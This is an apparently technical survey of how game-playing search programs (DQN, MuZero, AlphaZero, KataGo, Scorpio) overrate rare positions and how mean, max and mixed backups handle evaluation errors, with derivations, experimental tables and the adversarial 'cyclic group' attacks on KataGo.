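If missing training data cause the problem, an agent that uses the search during training should be affected less, because it will try the overrated actions, see the results and correct its estimates. Hallak and colleagues trained DQN agents this way, with no bias correction, for two days at each search depth on the same hardware. The DQN and Rainbow columns give published results after roughly the number of frames that DQN without search completes in two days.

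| Game | DQN | Rainbow | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,664 | 1,594 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 327 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,398 | 3,600 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 2,162 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 641,235 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

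Deeper search mostly helped, with dips at depth 3 in Breakout and depth 4 in Video Pinball. At depth 4 the agents beat Rainbow in four of the five games, although they had time for only about 1 million frames, compared with 30 million without search. Because they also had access to the emulator, which DQN and Rainbow did not, comparing the agents across depths is fairer than comparing them with DQN or Rainbow.

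### From Atari to board games

Unlike the Rainbow agents, a modern chess or Go program faces an opponent, usually backs up averages instead of maxima, and learned from games it played using search.

The opponent's replies can cancel some of the bias. Suppose a program has three equally good moves and normally plays only one of them. The leaf errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1 after the familiar move and 2 after the others. In a one-ply search, the familiar move scores 0 on average and the higher of the other two scores +1.13. If the search adds three opponent replies to each move, the opponent picks the lowest score, which lowers the noisier moves' scores more. The familiar move then averages −0.85, and so does the higher of the other two.

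This protection depends on the evaluator's errors differing from reply to reply. It disappears if the evaluator overrates every position after an unfamiliar move, as in the earlier pawn-structure example.

An experiment in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) tests the other two differences. It used MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, which learns a model of the game instead of receiving the rules. The agents had trained with Monte Carlo tree search, but at test time the researchers replaced it with breadth-first search, which expands every action in turn and plays the one with the highest value.

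Performance collapsed even when an exact simulator replaced the learned model. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with five actions, five expansions are enough to score every action once. An agent that picked the highest of those five scores did much worse than one that followed the network's move probabilities without any search. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value network probably makes larger errors after low-probability actions. So a program trained with one kind of search can still be misled by these errors when it later uses another kind.

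Monte Carlo tree search with the same networks and simulator did not collapse. Its selection rule uses the network's move probabilities, so it seldom visits the moves whose values are least reliable. This protection weakens in longer searches because they make more passes through unlikely moves. When Hamrick and colleagues put agents trained on a small maze game into new mazes, scores began to fall at 3,125 passes per move even with the exact simulator. The breadth-first test did not include Go or any other game with an opponent.

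*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured this protective effect directly. In three one-player tasks, the study compared the total reward that MuZero's model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to play. In the pole-balancing task, searches guided by the network's move probabilities followed sequences with smaller errors than searches that treated all actions alike. These errors are in MuZero's learned model. AlphaZero uses the exact rules instead of a learned model, but its value network has the same gaps in its training data as MuZero's.

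### Value errors in rare board-game positions

The clearest evidence from a two-player game comes from Connect Four, where a solver can compute the true result of any position. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) ranked positions by how often they appeared in the games of AlphaZero agents. The value network's squared error, measured against the solver, tended to be higher for rarer positions. Difficulty can't explain this, because the rarer positions were easier and took the solver exponentially less time.

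The ranking contains only positions that occurred in games. A search also scores many positions that never occur, and the trend suggests that the network's errors on those are at least as large. But squared error combines random scatter with any consistent error, so we can't tell from this result whether the network overrates rare positions or only judges them less precisely.

In *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026) studied evaluation errors in 9×9 Go. They gave an AlphaZero-type network an extra output that scores each move directly, as a Q-function does. In 8,192 opening positions, they compared that score with the network's value for the position after the move. The variance of the difference was larger for moves that had received less search in training. Within a position, the differences roughly followed a normal distribution, but with more extreme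 values than it predicts.

No solver supplied true values here, so the measurement resembles a Bellman error and also misses consistent mistakes. Moves with little search also received weaker training signals for the new output, so the measured contrast is probably larger than it would be in a standard network that scores only positions. Oren and colleagues warn that a search often visits a move heavily because its early scores happened to be high, which gives the move's value a selection bias that more visits do not remove at the usual rate.

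Individual errors can be very large. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examined a problem that Black can solve with a rare technique, letting White capture several stones and then capturing in return. The network scored one position at 0.99 for White and the next at −0.61 for Black. The study suggests that the pattern is too uncommon in the training data but did not test this explanation.

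Such errors can survive because self-play avoids the positions that would expose them. *Search-contempt* (2025) describes a tricky chess position that the standard search passes over, so the position never enters the training games and the network never learns its true value. The paper proposes a search that targets such positions, much as human and machine opponents have done in attacks on Go programs.

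*Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar remedy on a larger scale. The paper defines a position's regret as the average squared difference between the search's values and the final result, from that position to the end of the game. Most positions had a regret near zero, and a few had high regret. The method starts half of all training games from high-regret positions and repeats them until the regret falls. The average regret of these positions fell between when they entered the list of starting positions and when they left it, from 0.655 to 0.296 in 9×9 Go, from 0.828 to 0.638 in Othello and from 0.848 to 0.657 in Hex.

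Part of that fall is a selection effect. The method picks positions because their measured regret is high, and a single game's result is noisy, so a second measurement would be lower on average even if the network had learned nothing. The playing results don't have this problem. Tsai and colleagues continued training a strong 9×9 Go network that already won 69.3% of its games against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program. It won 70.2% after 40 more rounds of ordinary AlphaZero training, and 78.2% after 40 rounds with the new starting positions.

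## Mean, maximum and mixed backups in Monte Carlo tree search

When a search reaches a position that the network overrates, a max backup can pass that score up the tree, while a mean backup reduces its effect by averaging it with other evaluations. But the mean also averages the value of a good move with the values of the worse moves the search tried, so the choice of backup depends on which error does more harm.

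A backup should estimate the value of the best move, because that is what the player to move can obtain. Suppose a position has two moves with equal visit counts, and their scores have independent normal errors with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the moves are equally good, the mean is unbiased and the maximum is too high by $0.56\sigma$ on average. If one move is worse by $\Delta$, the mean is too low by $\Delta/2$ on average, while the maximum's bias shrinks. The two biases are equally large when $\Delta$ is about $0.6\sigma$, and the maximum is less biased when the gap is wider. Since $\sigma$ falls as playouts accumulate, a sensible rule might start with the mean and gradually shift to the maximum.

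### Four backups in 9×9 Go

Coulom built such a rule for Crazy Stone, a 9×9 Go program that evaluates positions with random playouts and counts the result in points. To compare backup rules, he sampled 1,500 positions from the program's games against itself, searched each with 524,288 playouts, and recorded the state of the search each time the number of playouts doubled. A rule's error is the value it gives after $S$ playouts minus a reference value from the same search after $2S$. The table shows the average error, with the root-mean-square error in brackets.

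| Playouts | Mean | Maximum | Robust max | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | −3.32 (6.44) | +37.00 (41.70) | +35.30 (39.60) | −1.43 (5.29) |
| 1,024 | −4.86 (6.26) | +7.91 (9.48) | +7.41 (8.82) | +0.13 (3.06) |
| 8,192 | −0.62 (2.23) | +1.47 (2.78) | +1.07 (2.42) | +0.32 (1.85) |
| 16,384 | −0.57 (2.34) | +0.01 (2.45) | −0.30 (2.40) | −0.19 (2.10) |
| 32,768 | −0.52 (2.15) | +0.10 (2.19) | −0.12 (2.26) | −0.02 (1.93) |
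| 65,536 | −0.50 (2.03) | +0.23 (1.83) | +0.01 (1.88) | +0.01 (1.70) |
| 262,144 | −0.58 (1.85) | +0.25 (1.49) | +0.07 (1.51) | −0.02 (1.39) |

An error of 37 points is very large on an 81-point board. Early in a game, 128 playouts amount to fewer than two per legal move, so the move with the highest average is whichever one had one or two lucky results.

By 16,384 playouts the maximum has almost no bias, but its root-mean-square error does not fall below the mean's until somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536. Before that its values are more scattered, so a programmer who looked only at bias would switch from the mean to the maximum too early. At 262,144 playouts the maximum's values are less scattered, with a spread of 1.47 points after subtracting bias, compared with 1.76 for the mean. Correcting the mean's pessimism would therefore not make it the better rule.

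Robust max returns the value of the move with the most playouts, which is usually also the move with the highest value. When the two differ, Coulom considers it wiser not to trust a high average based on fewer playouts. This precaution hardly helps at 128 playouts, probably because the selection rule sends playouts to moves with high averages, so at that stage the most visited move has also benefited from luck.

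Mix combines a move's value with the overall mean. Let $m$ be the mean of all $S$ playouts from the position, $q$ the value of its best move and $n$ the number of playouts that went to that move. On a 9×9 board, the usual case is

$$V=\frac{n\,q+w\,m}{n+w},\qquad w=162\,\max\!\left(1,\frac{S}{1296}\right).$$

The weight of $q$ is 11% with 200 playouts, 20 of them on the best move, and 86% with 10,000 playouts, 8,000 of them on the best move. Because $w$ eventually grows as $S/8$, the weight of $q$ never exceeds 8/9, so Mix never becomes a pure maximum. If another move has more playouts than the one with the highest value, Mix uses that move's value instead, provided it is above the mean. Coulom fitted this rule to the data. More formal methods would have had to assume independent errors, which is a poor assumption in Go because one reply often refutes several moves.

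The comparison favours Mix because the reference value also came from Mix, with twice as many playouts. If Mix makes the same error at both playout counts, that error cancels out, and an unbiased rule would appear to have an equal error in the opposite direction. This could matter for the half-point differences near the bottom of the table, but not for the 37 points at the top.

The crossover point also depends on how fast playout noise shrinks, so this table's figure of roughly 50,000 doesn't apply to a program with a fixed network, which has no such noise. The experiment applied all four rules to recorded searches, so it didn't measure playing strength.

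### How quickly the average reaches the best move's value

The mean falls short of the best move's value by the gap to each inferior move, weighted by that move's share of the visits:

$$Q_{\text{best}}-\sum_a\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,Q(s,a)=\sum_a\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,\big(Q_{\text{best}}-Q(s,a)\big).$$

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the inferior moves' shares of the visits shrink to zero under UCB1, but this can take a very long time. Suppose one move is worth 0.6 and nine others are worth 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the search sees these values without any error. UCB1 returns to an inferior move whenever its margin exceeds the best move's by 0.1. The first three rows below come from solving for the visit counts at which value plus margin is the same for all ten moves. The other rows come from the same calculation for PUCT with $c_{\text{puct}}=1$, on AlphaZero's scale from −1 to +1,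 where the gap is 0.2. The last column converts the result back to the scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection rule | Passes | Share on the best move | Mean backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 1,000 | 17% | 0.517 |
| UCB1 | 10,000 | 41% | 0.541 |
| UCB1 | 1,000,000 | 98% | 0.598 |
| PUCT, equal priors | 10,000 | 96% | 0.596 |
| PUCT, prior of 0.55 on the best move | 1,000 | 94% | 0.594 |
| PUCT, prior of 0.55 on the best move | 10,000 | 98% | 0.598 |

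With PUCT, a mean backup is close to a max backup after a few thousand passes. Most of the improvement over UCB1 comes from the formula itself, because PUCT's bonus shrinks in inverse proportion to the visit count, while UCB1's shrinks only with the square root of the count. A good prior brings the mean close to the max sooner. Experimental evidence that averaging is harmful under UCB1 may therefore have little relevance to a program like AlphaZero.

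When the search has concentrated its passes on one move, that move's average responds slowly to a change in the evaluations. In *MCTS with minmax backup operator?*, a 2018 thread on the chess-programming forum TalkChess, hgm argued that the score of a chess position often stays level until the tree is large enough to contain some tactic, and then changes abruptly. If a move has averaged +0.10 over 10,000 passes when the search finds a refutation, and every new evaluation is −0.50, the average needs another 2,000 passes to reach zero. A minimax value would drop as soon as the refutation entered the tree.

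### Rules between the mean and the maximum

The power mean covers the whole range with a single parameter. Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, use it in a search called Power-UCT, which otherwise works like UCT:

$$V(s)=\left(\sum_a\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}\,Q(s,a)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean equals the ordinary mean at $p=1$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. Suppose one move is worth 0.5 and has 99% of the visits, while another scores 0.9 on the remaining 1%. The mean is 0.504 and the maximum is 0.9. The power mean is 0.506 for $p=2$ and 0.58 for $p=10$, so a high score based on few visits raises the result only partway to the maximum.

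The formula needs positive values, so a program with scores between −1 and +1 has to shift them first, and the result depends on the shift. Adding 1 to both values before applying the formula with $p=10$, then subtracting 1 from the result, gives 0.51 instead of 0.58. Dam and colleagues proved that Power-UCT converges to the optimal choice and reported that it learned faster and better than UCT on standard planning problems. Those problems have no opponent. In a two-player game, the formula would have to be applied to the opponent's choices from the opponent's point of view.

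Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016), in *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, borrowed a different family of rules from reinforcement learning. After each pass, a return $q$ travels back up the path. At every position the program first averages $q$ into the stored value of the move it played, and then changes $q$ before passing it on:

$$q\leftarrow(1-\lambda)\max_{a'}Q(s,a')+\lambda\,q.$$

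With $\lambda=1$, the rule is the ordinary mean backup. With $\lambda=0$, the parent receives the highest value among the moves tried so far, regardless of which move the pass played. This still differs from minimax because the parent stores the average of all the maxima it has received, including the early, unreliable ones.

To test the backup alone, Khandelwal and colleagues made the search try all actions equally often. They used 12 problems from a planning competition, with 10,000 passes before each action. Setting $\lambda$ below 1 beat the mean significantly in four problems. The best setting in Elevators, $\lambda=0$, raised the average reward from −109.7 to −84.0, and the best in Triangle Tireworld, $\lambda=0.7$, raised it from 40.8 to 65.9. In three other problems, no setting beat the plain mean. Computing time differed by less than 10% between rules.

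A second test shows when the maximum helps. An agent crosses a 9×9 grid to a goal worth 100 points, losing a point per step. Khandelwal and colleagues randomly placed squares that end the attempt without a reward, and varied how many there were.

| Squares that end the attempt | Mean (λ = 1) | λ = 0.4 | Maximum (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
| 9 | −1.3 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
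| 15 | −2.2 | 24.1 | 31.8 |

On the open grid, many routes reach the goal, and averaging gives the best estimates. With only three traps, most random continuations fail, and the few that succeed have little effect on the average. But trying all actions equally often is also the worst case for a mean backup, because the visits never concentrate on the good moves. A normal selection rule should narrow the gap, but in Elevators the mean did no better with a carefully tuned UCT.

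### Keeping two values for each position

A program can also avoid the choice by storing both. Lanctot, Winands and colleagues, in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups*, average the playout results as usual, and separately back up the scores of a handwritten evaluator by minimax. The selection rule uses a blend of the two in place of the average:

$$\hat Q(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\,v(s,a).$$

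Here $v(s,a)$ is the minimax value from the evaluator. It affects which moves the search explores but is not included in the playout averages. The final move is still the one with the most visits.

In Breakthrough, a game in which both players race their pieces across an 8×8 board, the method with $\alpha=0.4$ won 82% of games against the same program without the minimax values. Part of that gain could have come from simply having an evaluator, so Lanctot and colleagues also tested a version that blended in the evaluator's direct score for the position after each move. The program with minimax values won 68% of games against that version, so backing up the scores improved play more than using them directly.

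They also tested implicit minimax against a program that averages until a position has had a certain number of visits and then backs up the maximum of the playout averages. Implicit minimax won 82% of games when the opponent switched after 100 visits, and 64% when it switched after 10,000. A version of implicit minimax with $\alpha=0.6$ won 63% against a program that never switched. Switching to the maximum early therefore clearly hurt the opponent, as Coulom's figures would predict, while switching late seems to have helped it little.

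In Lines of Action, where players try to connect all their pieces, implicit minimax won 60% of games at one second per move and 64% at ten seconds when both programs used only the basic selection rule. When both also had a bonus for promising types of move, its win rate fell to 50.6% over 32,000 games. The bonus has a similar role to a network's prior, so a program with a good prior may have little to gain from this mixture. Implicit minimax brought no significant improvement in Chinese Checkers or the card game Hearts. Lanctot and colleagues believe the method needs an evaluator that detects short-term tactics and playouts that capture long-term strategy.

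### AlphaZero's case for averaging

None of these rules was designed for a neural network's errors, but Silver and colleagues cite those errors in defending AlphaZero's mean backup. They argue that a deep network represents positions better than a weighted sum of features but may also make spurious errors. Averaging over a large subtree tends to cancel these errors, whereas alpha-beta search computes an explicit minimax and so carries the biggest ones to the root.

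Averaging does reduce noise in Monte Carlo tree search. Each pass normally evaluates a new position, so if 800 evaluations had independent errors, their average would have about 1/28 of the noise of a single evaluation. A minimax root score is copied from one leaf and gets no such reduction. The benefit of averaging shrinks the more correlated the leaves' errors are.

The claim about the biggest errors is true of one-ply search among equal moves, but it is too strong when players alternate, because the opponent's choices filter out many of the scores that are extreme in the program's favour. In the deep tree with three equal moves everywhere, the root score settled only about half a standard deviation above the average leaf score. Evert made a related objection in a 2018 TalkChess thread, *comparing minimax and averaging MCTS with alphabeta rollouts*, that backing up the highest score is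 not the same as backing up the largest error.

The match results don't show whether the backup rule helped AlphaZero. It won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72, but the programs also had different evaluators, selection methods and hardware. AlphaZero ran on four specialised chips and searched 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's strength also rose faster with thinking time, but the same differences could explain that. No experiment in the paper changes only the backup rule.

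Silver and colleagues added that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had not yet been able to compete with programs that used faster, handcrafted evaluators. That changed in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small, fast neural evaluator and kept its alpha-beta search. It then won the Top Chess Engine Championship repeatedly, against rivals including Leela. Minimax over a network's scores can therefore produce world-class chess. This doesn't show that minimax would suit AlphaZero's network, which is much larger and too slow to score tens of millions of positions per second.

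One contributor to the same TalkChess thread proposed a cleaner test, putting Leela's network into an alpha-beta program and playing it against Leela. But this would still change which positions are searched as well as how their values are backed up.

### Chess and shogi programs with minimax backups

Daniel Shawul, who wrote the chess program Scorpio, changed the backup within Monte Carlo tree search. In December 2017, Shawul reported in *Search traps in MCTS and chess* that a minimax backup seemed to play much better than averaging, but the minimax version also picked its final move by score instead of visit count. In later tests, Shawul corrected two errors. The program had averaged scores in pawns, which are not proportional to winning chances, and it had used minimax near the leaves even in the versions that were meant to average. Shawul (2018) confirmed that the program was averaging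 winning chances.

In the thread with Evert's objection, Shawul posted these Elo ratings from a later tournament, played at one minute per game plus a tenth of a second per move. A 150-point lead means an expected score of about 70%.

| Backup in Scorpio | Rating |
|---|---|
| Minimax | 425 |
| Three parts minimax, one part average | 321 |
| Minimax, averaged with the position's older values | −58 |
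| Average, including older values | −194 |
| Average of the moves' current values only | −672 |

According to Shawul, AlphaZero's rule corresponds to the fourth row, so the relevant gap is 619 points, not the 1,097 between the top and bottom rows. The version in the third row takes the best move's value, like minimax, but averages it with the position's earlier values in the search. It is only 136 points better than full averaging and 483 points worse than pure minimax. Much of Scorpio's loss of strength therefore seems to come from keeping outdated values, which is hgm's complaint, and less from mixing good moves with bad ones.

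Scorpio had no neural network and no prior to direct its visits. It scored positions with a handwritten evaluator after resolving captures. Shawul also lowered the exploration constant while developing the minimax version, which may have suited that version better than the others. Baier and Winands (2018), in *MCTS-Minimax Hybrids with State Evaluations*, likewise attribute Monte Carlo tree search's weakness in tactical games partly to averaging, and partly to its selective search.

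Shawul's results prompted Coulom to try minimax in a shogi program modelled on AlphaZero, with a network that supplied both values and move probabilities. In the thread with hgm, Coulom reported that the change made the program about 150 Elo points weaker at 40 playouts per move. Of these tests, this one comes closest to AlphaZero's own situation, and it supports averaging. But it was a quick trial that Coulom described in one sentence, and its searches were far shorter than the 800 playouts AlphaZero used even in training. A search of 40 playouts has few outdated values to discard and little chance to correct a bad leaf, so the result doesn't contradict Scorpio's.

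As an alternative to the cancelling-errors explanation, Coulom suggested that the mean's bias helps the search find its mistakes, even though it makes the reported values less accurate. The search visits an overrated move more often and eventually finds the mistake, but an underrated move may get no further visits, so its score stays wrong. A mean backup underestimates the position for the player to move, so the previous player's move looks better than it is and gets the visits that would expose an error. Nobody in the thread tested the idea.

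In the same post, Coulom said that early attempts to mix averaging with minimax in Crazy Stone had never done better than averaging. This seems to conflict with the 2006 table, where Mix was the most accurate rule at every length shown. Both can be true if Coulom meant playing strength, which would make this another case of more accurate values not leading to better moves.

### Recent comparisons

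*Agent Alpha* (2026) compares max and mean backups outside games, in a language-model agent that operates a computer through its screen and uses tree search to plan its actions. Replacing the max backup with a mean, with everything else unchanged, reduced the agent's success rate from 64.3% to 45.4%. The search ran for at most 20 iterations and considered five candidate actions at each expansion, so visits had little time to concentrate on a few actions. The task also favours the maximum, because the agent needs only one sequence of actions that works and has no opponent to steer it away from that sequence.

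The broadest comparison for two-player games is *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025), which covers 22 games, with about 2,700 matches per game for each algorithm and 10 seconds per move. One of the algorithms, unbounded minimax, grows its tree unevenly like Monte Carlo tree search, but always follows the move with the highest value and backs up values by minimax. Another is AlphaZero's search without the move probabilities. All the algorithms used the same learned evaluators and played against the same opponent, a faster parallel version of unbounded minimax. Scores range from −100% (every match lost) to +100% (every match won).

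| Search | Average over 22 games | Chess | 9×9 Go | 11×11 Hex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded minimax, most selected move | −23% | −33% | −8% | −13% |
| Unbounded minimax, highest-valued move | −34% | −42% | −23% | −25% |
| Monte Carlo tree search with the evaluator | −77% | −86% | −26% | −98% |

Averaging performed nearly as well as the ordinary version of unbounded minimax in 9×9 Go, but much worse in chess and Hex. The two searches differ in more than the backup, since unbounded minimax also has no exploration bonus. The evaluators came from Cohen-Solal's training method, which uses a minimax search, and a network can do worse when a different search reaches unfamiliar positions. The training method also produces no move probabilities, the component that would help averaging most, so Cohen-Solal left AlphaZero's complete search out of the comparison.

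The first two rows use the same search and minimax backup, and differ only in how the program picks its final move. Choosing the move selected most often during the search, instead of the one with the highest final value, improved the average score by 11 percentage points. When both sides used the faster parallel version, it raised the score from 0% to +9%. Cohen-Solal compares this to a vote, because the most selected move is the one that ranked first most often during the search. A single overrated leaf that appears late can change which move has the highest value, but it can't undo thousands of earlier selections. A designer who prefers minimax values inside the tree can therefore still choose the final move by visit count, as AlphaZero does.

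## Where averaging leaves the error in place

Averaging reliably cancels errors only if they are independent and each evaluation's weight doesn't depend on its error. Tree search usually breaks both conditions. It scores many related positions that the network misjudges in the same way, and it sends more passes to moves that score well. Averaging can also turn correct evaluations into a wrong value when one reply decides the game, because it mixes that reply's value with those of harmless replies.

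### Visits that follow the errors

Let $w_a$ be move $a$'s share of the visits at a position, and $x_a=\mu_a+\varepsilon_a$ its score. Suppose the errors stay fixed during the search and average zero over many such positions. The mean backup $\sum_a w_a x_a$ then differs from the same weighted average of the true values by

$$E\Big[\sum_a w_a(x_a-\mu_a)\Big]=\sum_a E[w_a\varepsilon_a]=\sum_a\operatorname{Cov}(w_a,\varepsilon_a).$$

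The last step holds because the covariance is $E[w_a\varepsilon_a]-E[w_a]E[\varepsilon_a]$ and the second term is zero. If the search fixed each move's share of visits in advance, every covariance would be zero and the average would be unbiased. But UCB1 and PUCT give a move more visits when its score is higher, so a positive error increases the move's share and makes the covariance positive. The mean backup is therefore biased upward from the perspective of the player to move.

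Suppose two drawn moves have equal priors and score +0.10 and −0.10, and every evaluation below a move repeats that move's error. If the search visited both equally, the errors would cancel and the average would be the correct value of 0. But PUCT with $c_{\text{puct}}=1$ gives the overrated move 78% of the first 50 passes, 92% of the first 800 and 98% of the first 10,000. Over those same counts, the mean backup rises from +0.055 to +0.084 and then +0.095, close to the +0.10 that a max backup would give from the start.

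A mean backup also includes the values of inferior moves, which pull it down. Its total error relative to the best move's value is

$$E[Q]-\mu_{\text{best}}=\sum_a\operatorname{Cov}(w_a,\varepsilon_a)-E\Big[\sum_a w_a(\mu_{\text{best}}-\mu_a)\Big].$$

Including inferior moves in the mean lowers it, which can cancel the upward bias from choosing the highest noisy evaluation. A mean backup that is right on average after 800 passes may therefore be too high after 10,000, when inferior moves make up a much smaller share of the mean.

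### A proof that needs fixed weights

Qin, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Agentic Memory for GUI Agent*, describe an agent that operates phone apps by searching a stored map of screens and actions. For each action, a network predicts the chance of completing the task if the agent chose all its later actions at random. They set each action's training target to the plain average of the values of the actions that follow it. They prove that if those values are unbiased, the average is unbiased too.

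The proof is correct for this backup. Each of the $n$ following actions has the fixed weight $1/n$, so all the covariances are zero, and it doesn't matter whether the errors are correlated with one another.

When the agent uses the network, however, it runs a Monte Carlo tree search that selects actions with a rule like UCB1 and averages their values, weighted by visit count. The lemma does not cover that average. Qin and colleagues set out to bound its bias, but they bound only the errors in the training targets and the trained network, not the effect of the visits.

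Even a perfect network would not close this gap. Suppose a screen has two buttons, one that completes the task and one that makes it impossible. The screen's value under random choices is 0.5, but the search soon sends most passes to the button that completes the task, so the search's average for the screen approaches 1. That average is more useful to an agent that needs only one working path. In tests, the search also found better paths than always taking the action with the highest predicted value. The gap therefore weakens the guarantee but does not show that the agent chooses badly.

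### Playouts bring new noise

With random playouts, every new visit to a move draws new noise, and this changes the result. Let $N_k$ be the number of playouts that move $k$ receives, $S_k$ the sum of their results, and $\mu_k$ the average that endless playouts would approach. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, prove that $E[S_k]=\mu_k E[N_k]$, even if earlier results determine how many playouts a move gets. The reason is that the search has to commit to each playout before seeing its result. Writing the move's average as $\bar x_k=S_k/N_k$ and expanding $E[\bar x_k N_k]$ gives

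$$E[\bar x_k]-\mu_k=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\bar x_k,N_k)}{E[N_k]}.$$

A search that favours moves with good results makes each move's average too low. Suppose a drawn move gets one playout, equally likely to score +1 or −1, and nine more only if it wins the first. After a loss, its average stays at −1. After a win, the nine new playouts score 0 on average, which brings the move's expected average down to +0.1. Across both cases the expected average is −0.45, although the move is worth 0.

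The mean backup above these moves removes this bias. It divides the sum of all results by the total number of playouts $n$, so its expected value is $\sum_k\mu_k E[N_k]/n$, the average of the $\mu_k$ weighted by expected visits. The averages that are far too low come from moves with few playouts, so they get little weight. Sampling noise therefore adds no selection bias to a mean backup, as long as $n$ is fixed in advance and each move's playouts keep the same long-run average. But if random play consistently overrates a move, new playouts repeat that error and the search visits the move more often.

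Picking a move by its average brings the bias back. Shin and colleagues show that choosing the option with the best results, or stopping when the results look good, raises the average. If a program plays out a move with a 50% chance of winning until its first win, the recorded win rate averages 69%. When a search favours lucky moves, stops early and then picks a winner, these effects work in opposite directions, and the overall bias can be positive or negative.

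lil'UCB is a method for finding the best of several options. It samples them much as UCB1 does, stops once one option has a large enough share of the samples, and returns that option. The returned option's average is provably always too high in expectation. In simulations, the bias was larger when the options were further apart in value, because the method stopped after fewer samples. A game program that ends its search early when one move has a large lead in visits does something similar, but the proof does not extend to PUCT.

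A search that uses a neural network lies between these cases. Each visit normally evaluates a new position, so the error specific to one position changes from visit to visit, as playout noise does. The error shared by all positions below a move stays fixed and can keep drawing visits to that move.

### Errors that a whole subtree shares

The earlier model of correlated errors also gives the noise of an average. If $k$ errors each have standard deviation $\sigma$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, averaging them leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the individual part by $k$:

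$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\varepsilon)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

The table shows the standard deviation of the average as a percentage of $\sigma$.

| Correlation | 10 evaluations | 800 evaluations | 1,000,000 evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 33% | 11% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.3 | 61% | 55% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When the errors of 800 evaluations have a correlation of 0.3, averaging them reduces noise little more than averaging three independent evaluations. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to detect in a sample of positions, makes the noise of the average three times what it would be with independent errors.

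Unlike an error common to the whole tree, an error shared only by the positions below one move can change which move the search chooses. Suppose two drawn moves each have 400 evaluations below them, and the errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each subtree and none between the two. The higher average is then expected to be too high by $0.31\sigma$, and even a million evaluations would hardly reduce this bias. Backing up the maximum would not help either, because the leaf value it copies contains the same shared error.

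A constant correlation is a simplification, since the network's error may shrink a few moves later. In the chess position from *Search-contempt*, the network's score was 0.004, while search gave −0.82. One move later the network's score was about −0.34, so a short search corrects much of the error. The Go problem with the rare capturing technique is harder, because the network's evaluation still favoured the wrong side one move later. On this problem, a solver that stored patterns and reused them across positions ran about 11 times faster. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* attributes the gain to quicker correction of the search's values, which makes sense if the same error has to be corrected in many positions.

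### Cyclic groups in Go

The best-documented shared error in a strong program concerns rings of stones in Go. A connected group of stones stays on the board only while it touches an empty point. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacker learned only from games against a fixed copy of KataGo, and its tree search used KataGo's own network to predict replies. The attacker builds a small group, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo fails to rescue the ring and loses all of it. The attacker otherwise plays poorly, and amateurs can beat it.

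KataGo's developer, writing as lightvector in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, suggests that the network may fail because it learned to judge a group by following its stones in every direction and adding up the liberties until the group ends. A large ring has no end, so the count includes the same liberties several times and the group looks safe. Such a rule works in more than 99.9% of natural games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better one.

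If this is right, the network will overrate every position in which the threatened ring is still on the board, so evaluating thousands of them will give the same wrong answer. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether the cause is the use of convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and it had the same weakness.

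The table gives the attackers' win rates for different amounts of search by the program under attack. The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*, a website with games from this research.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | no search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
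| KataGo, May 2023, after some training on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, after some training on ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, after more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo variant after nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

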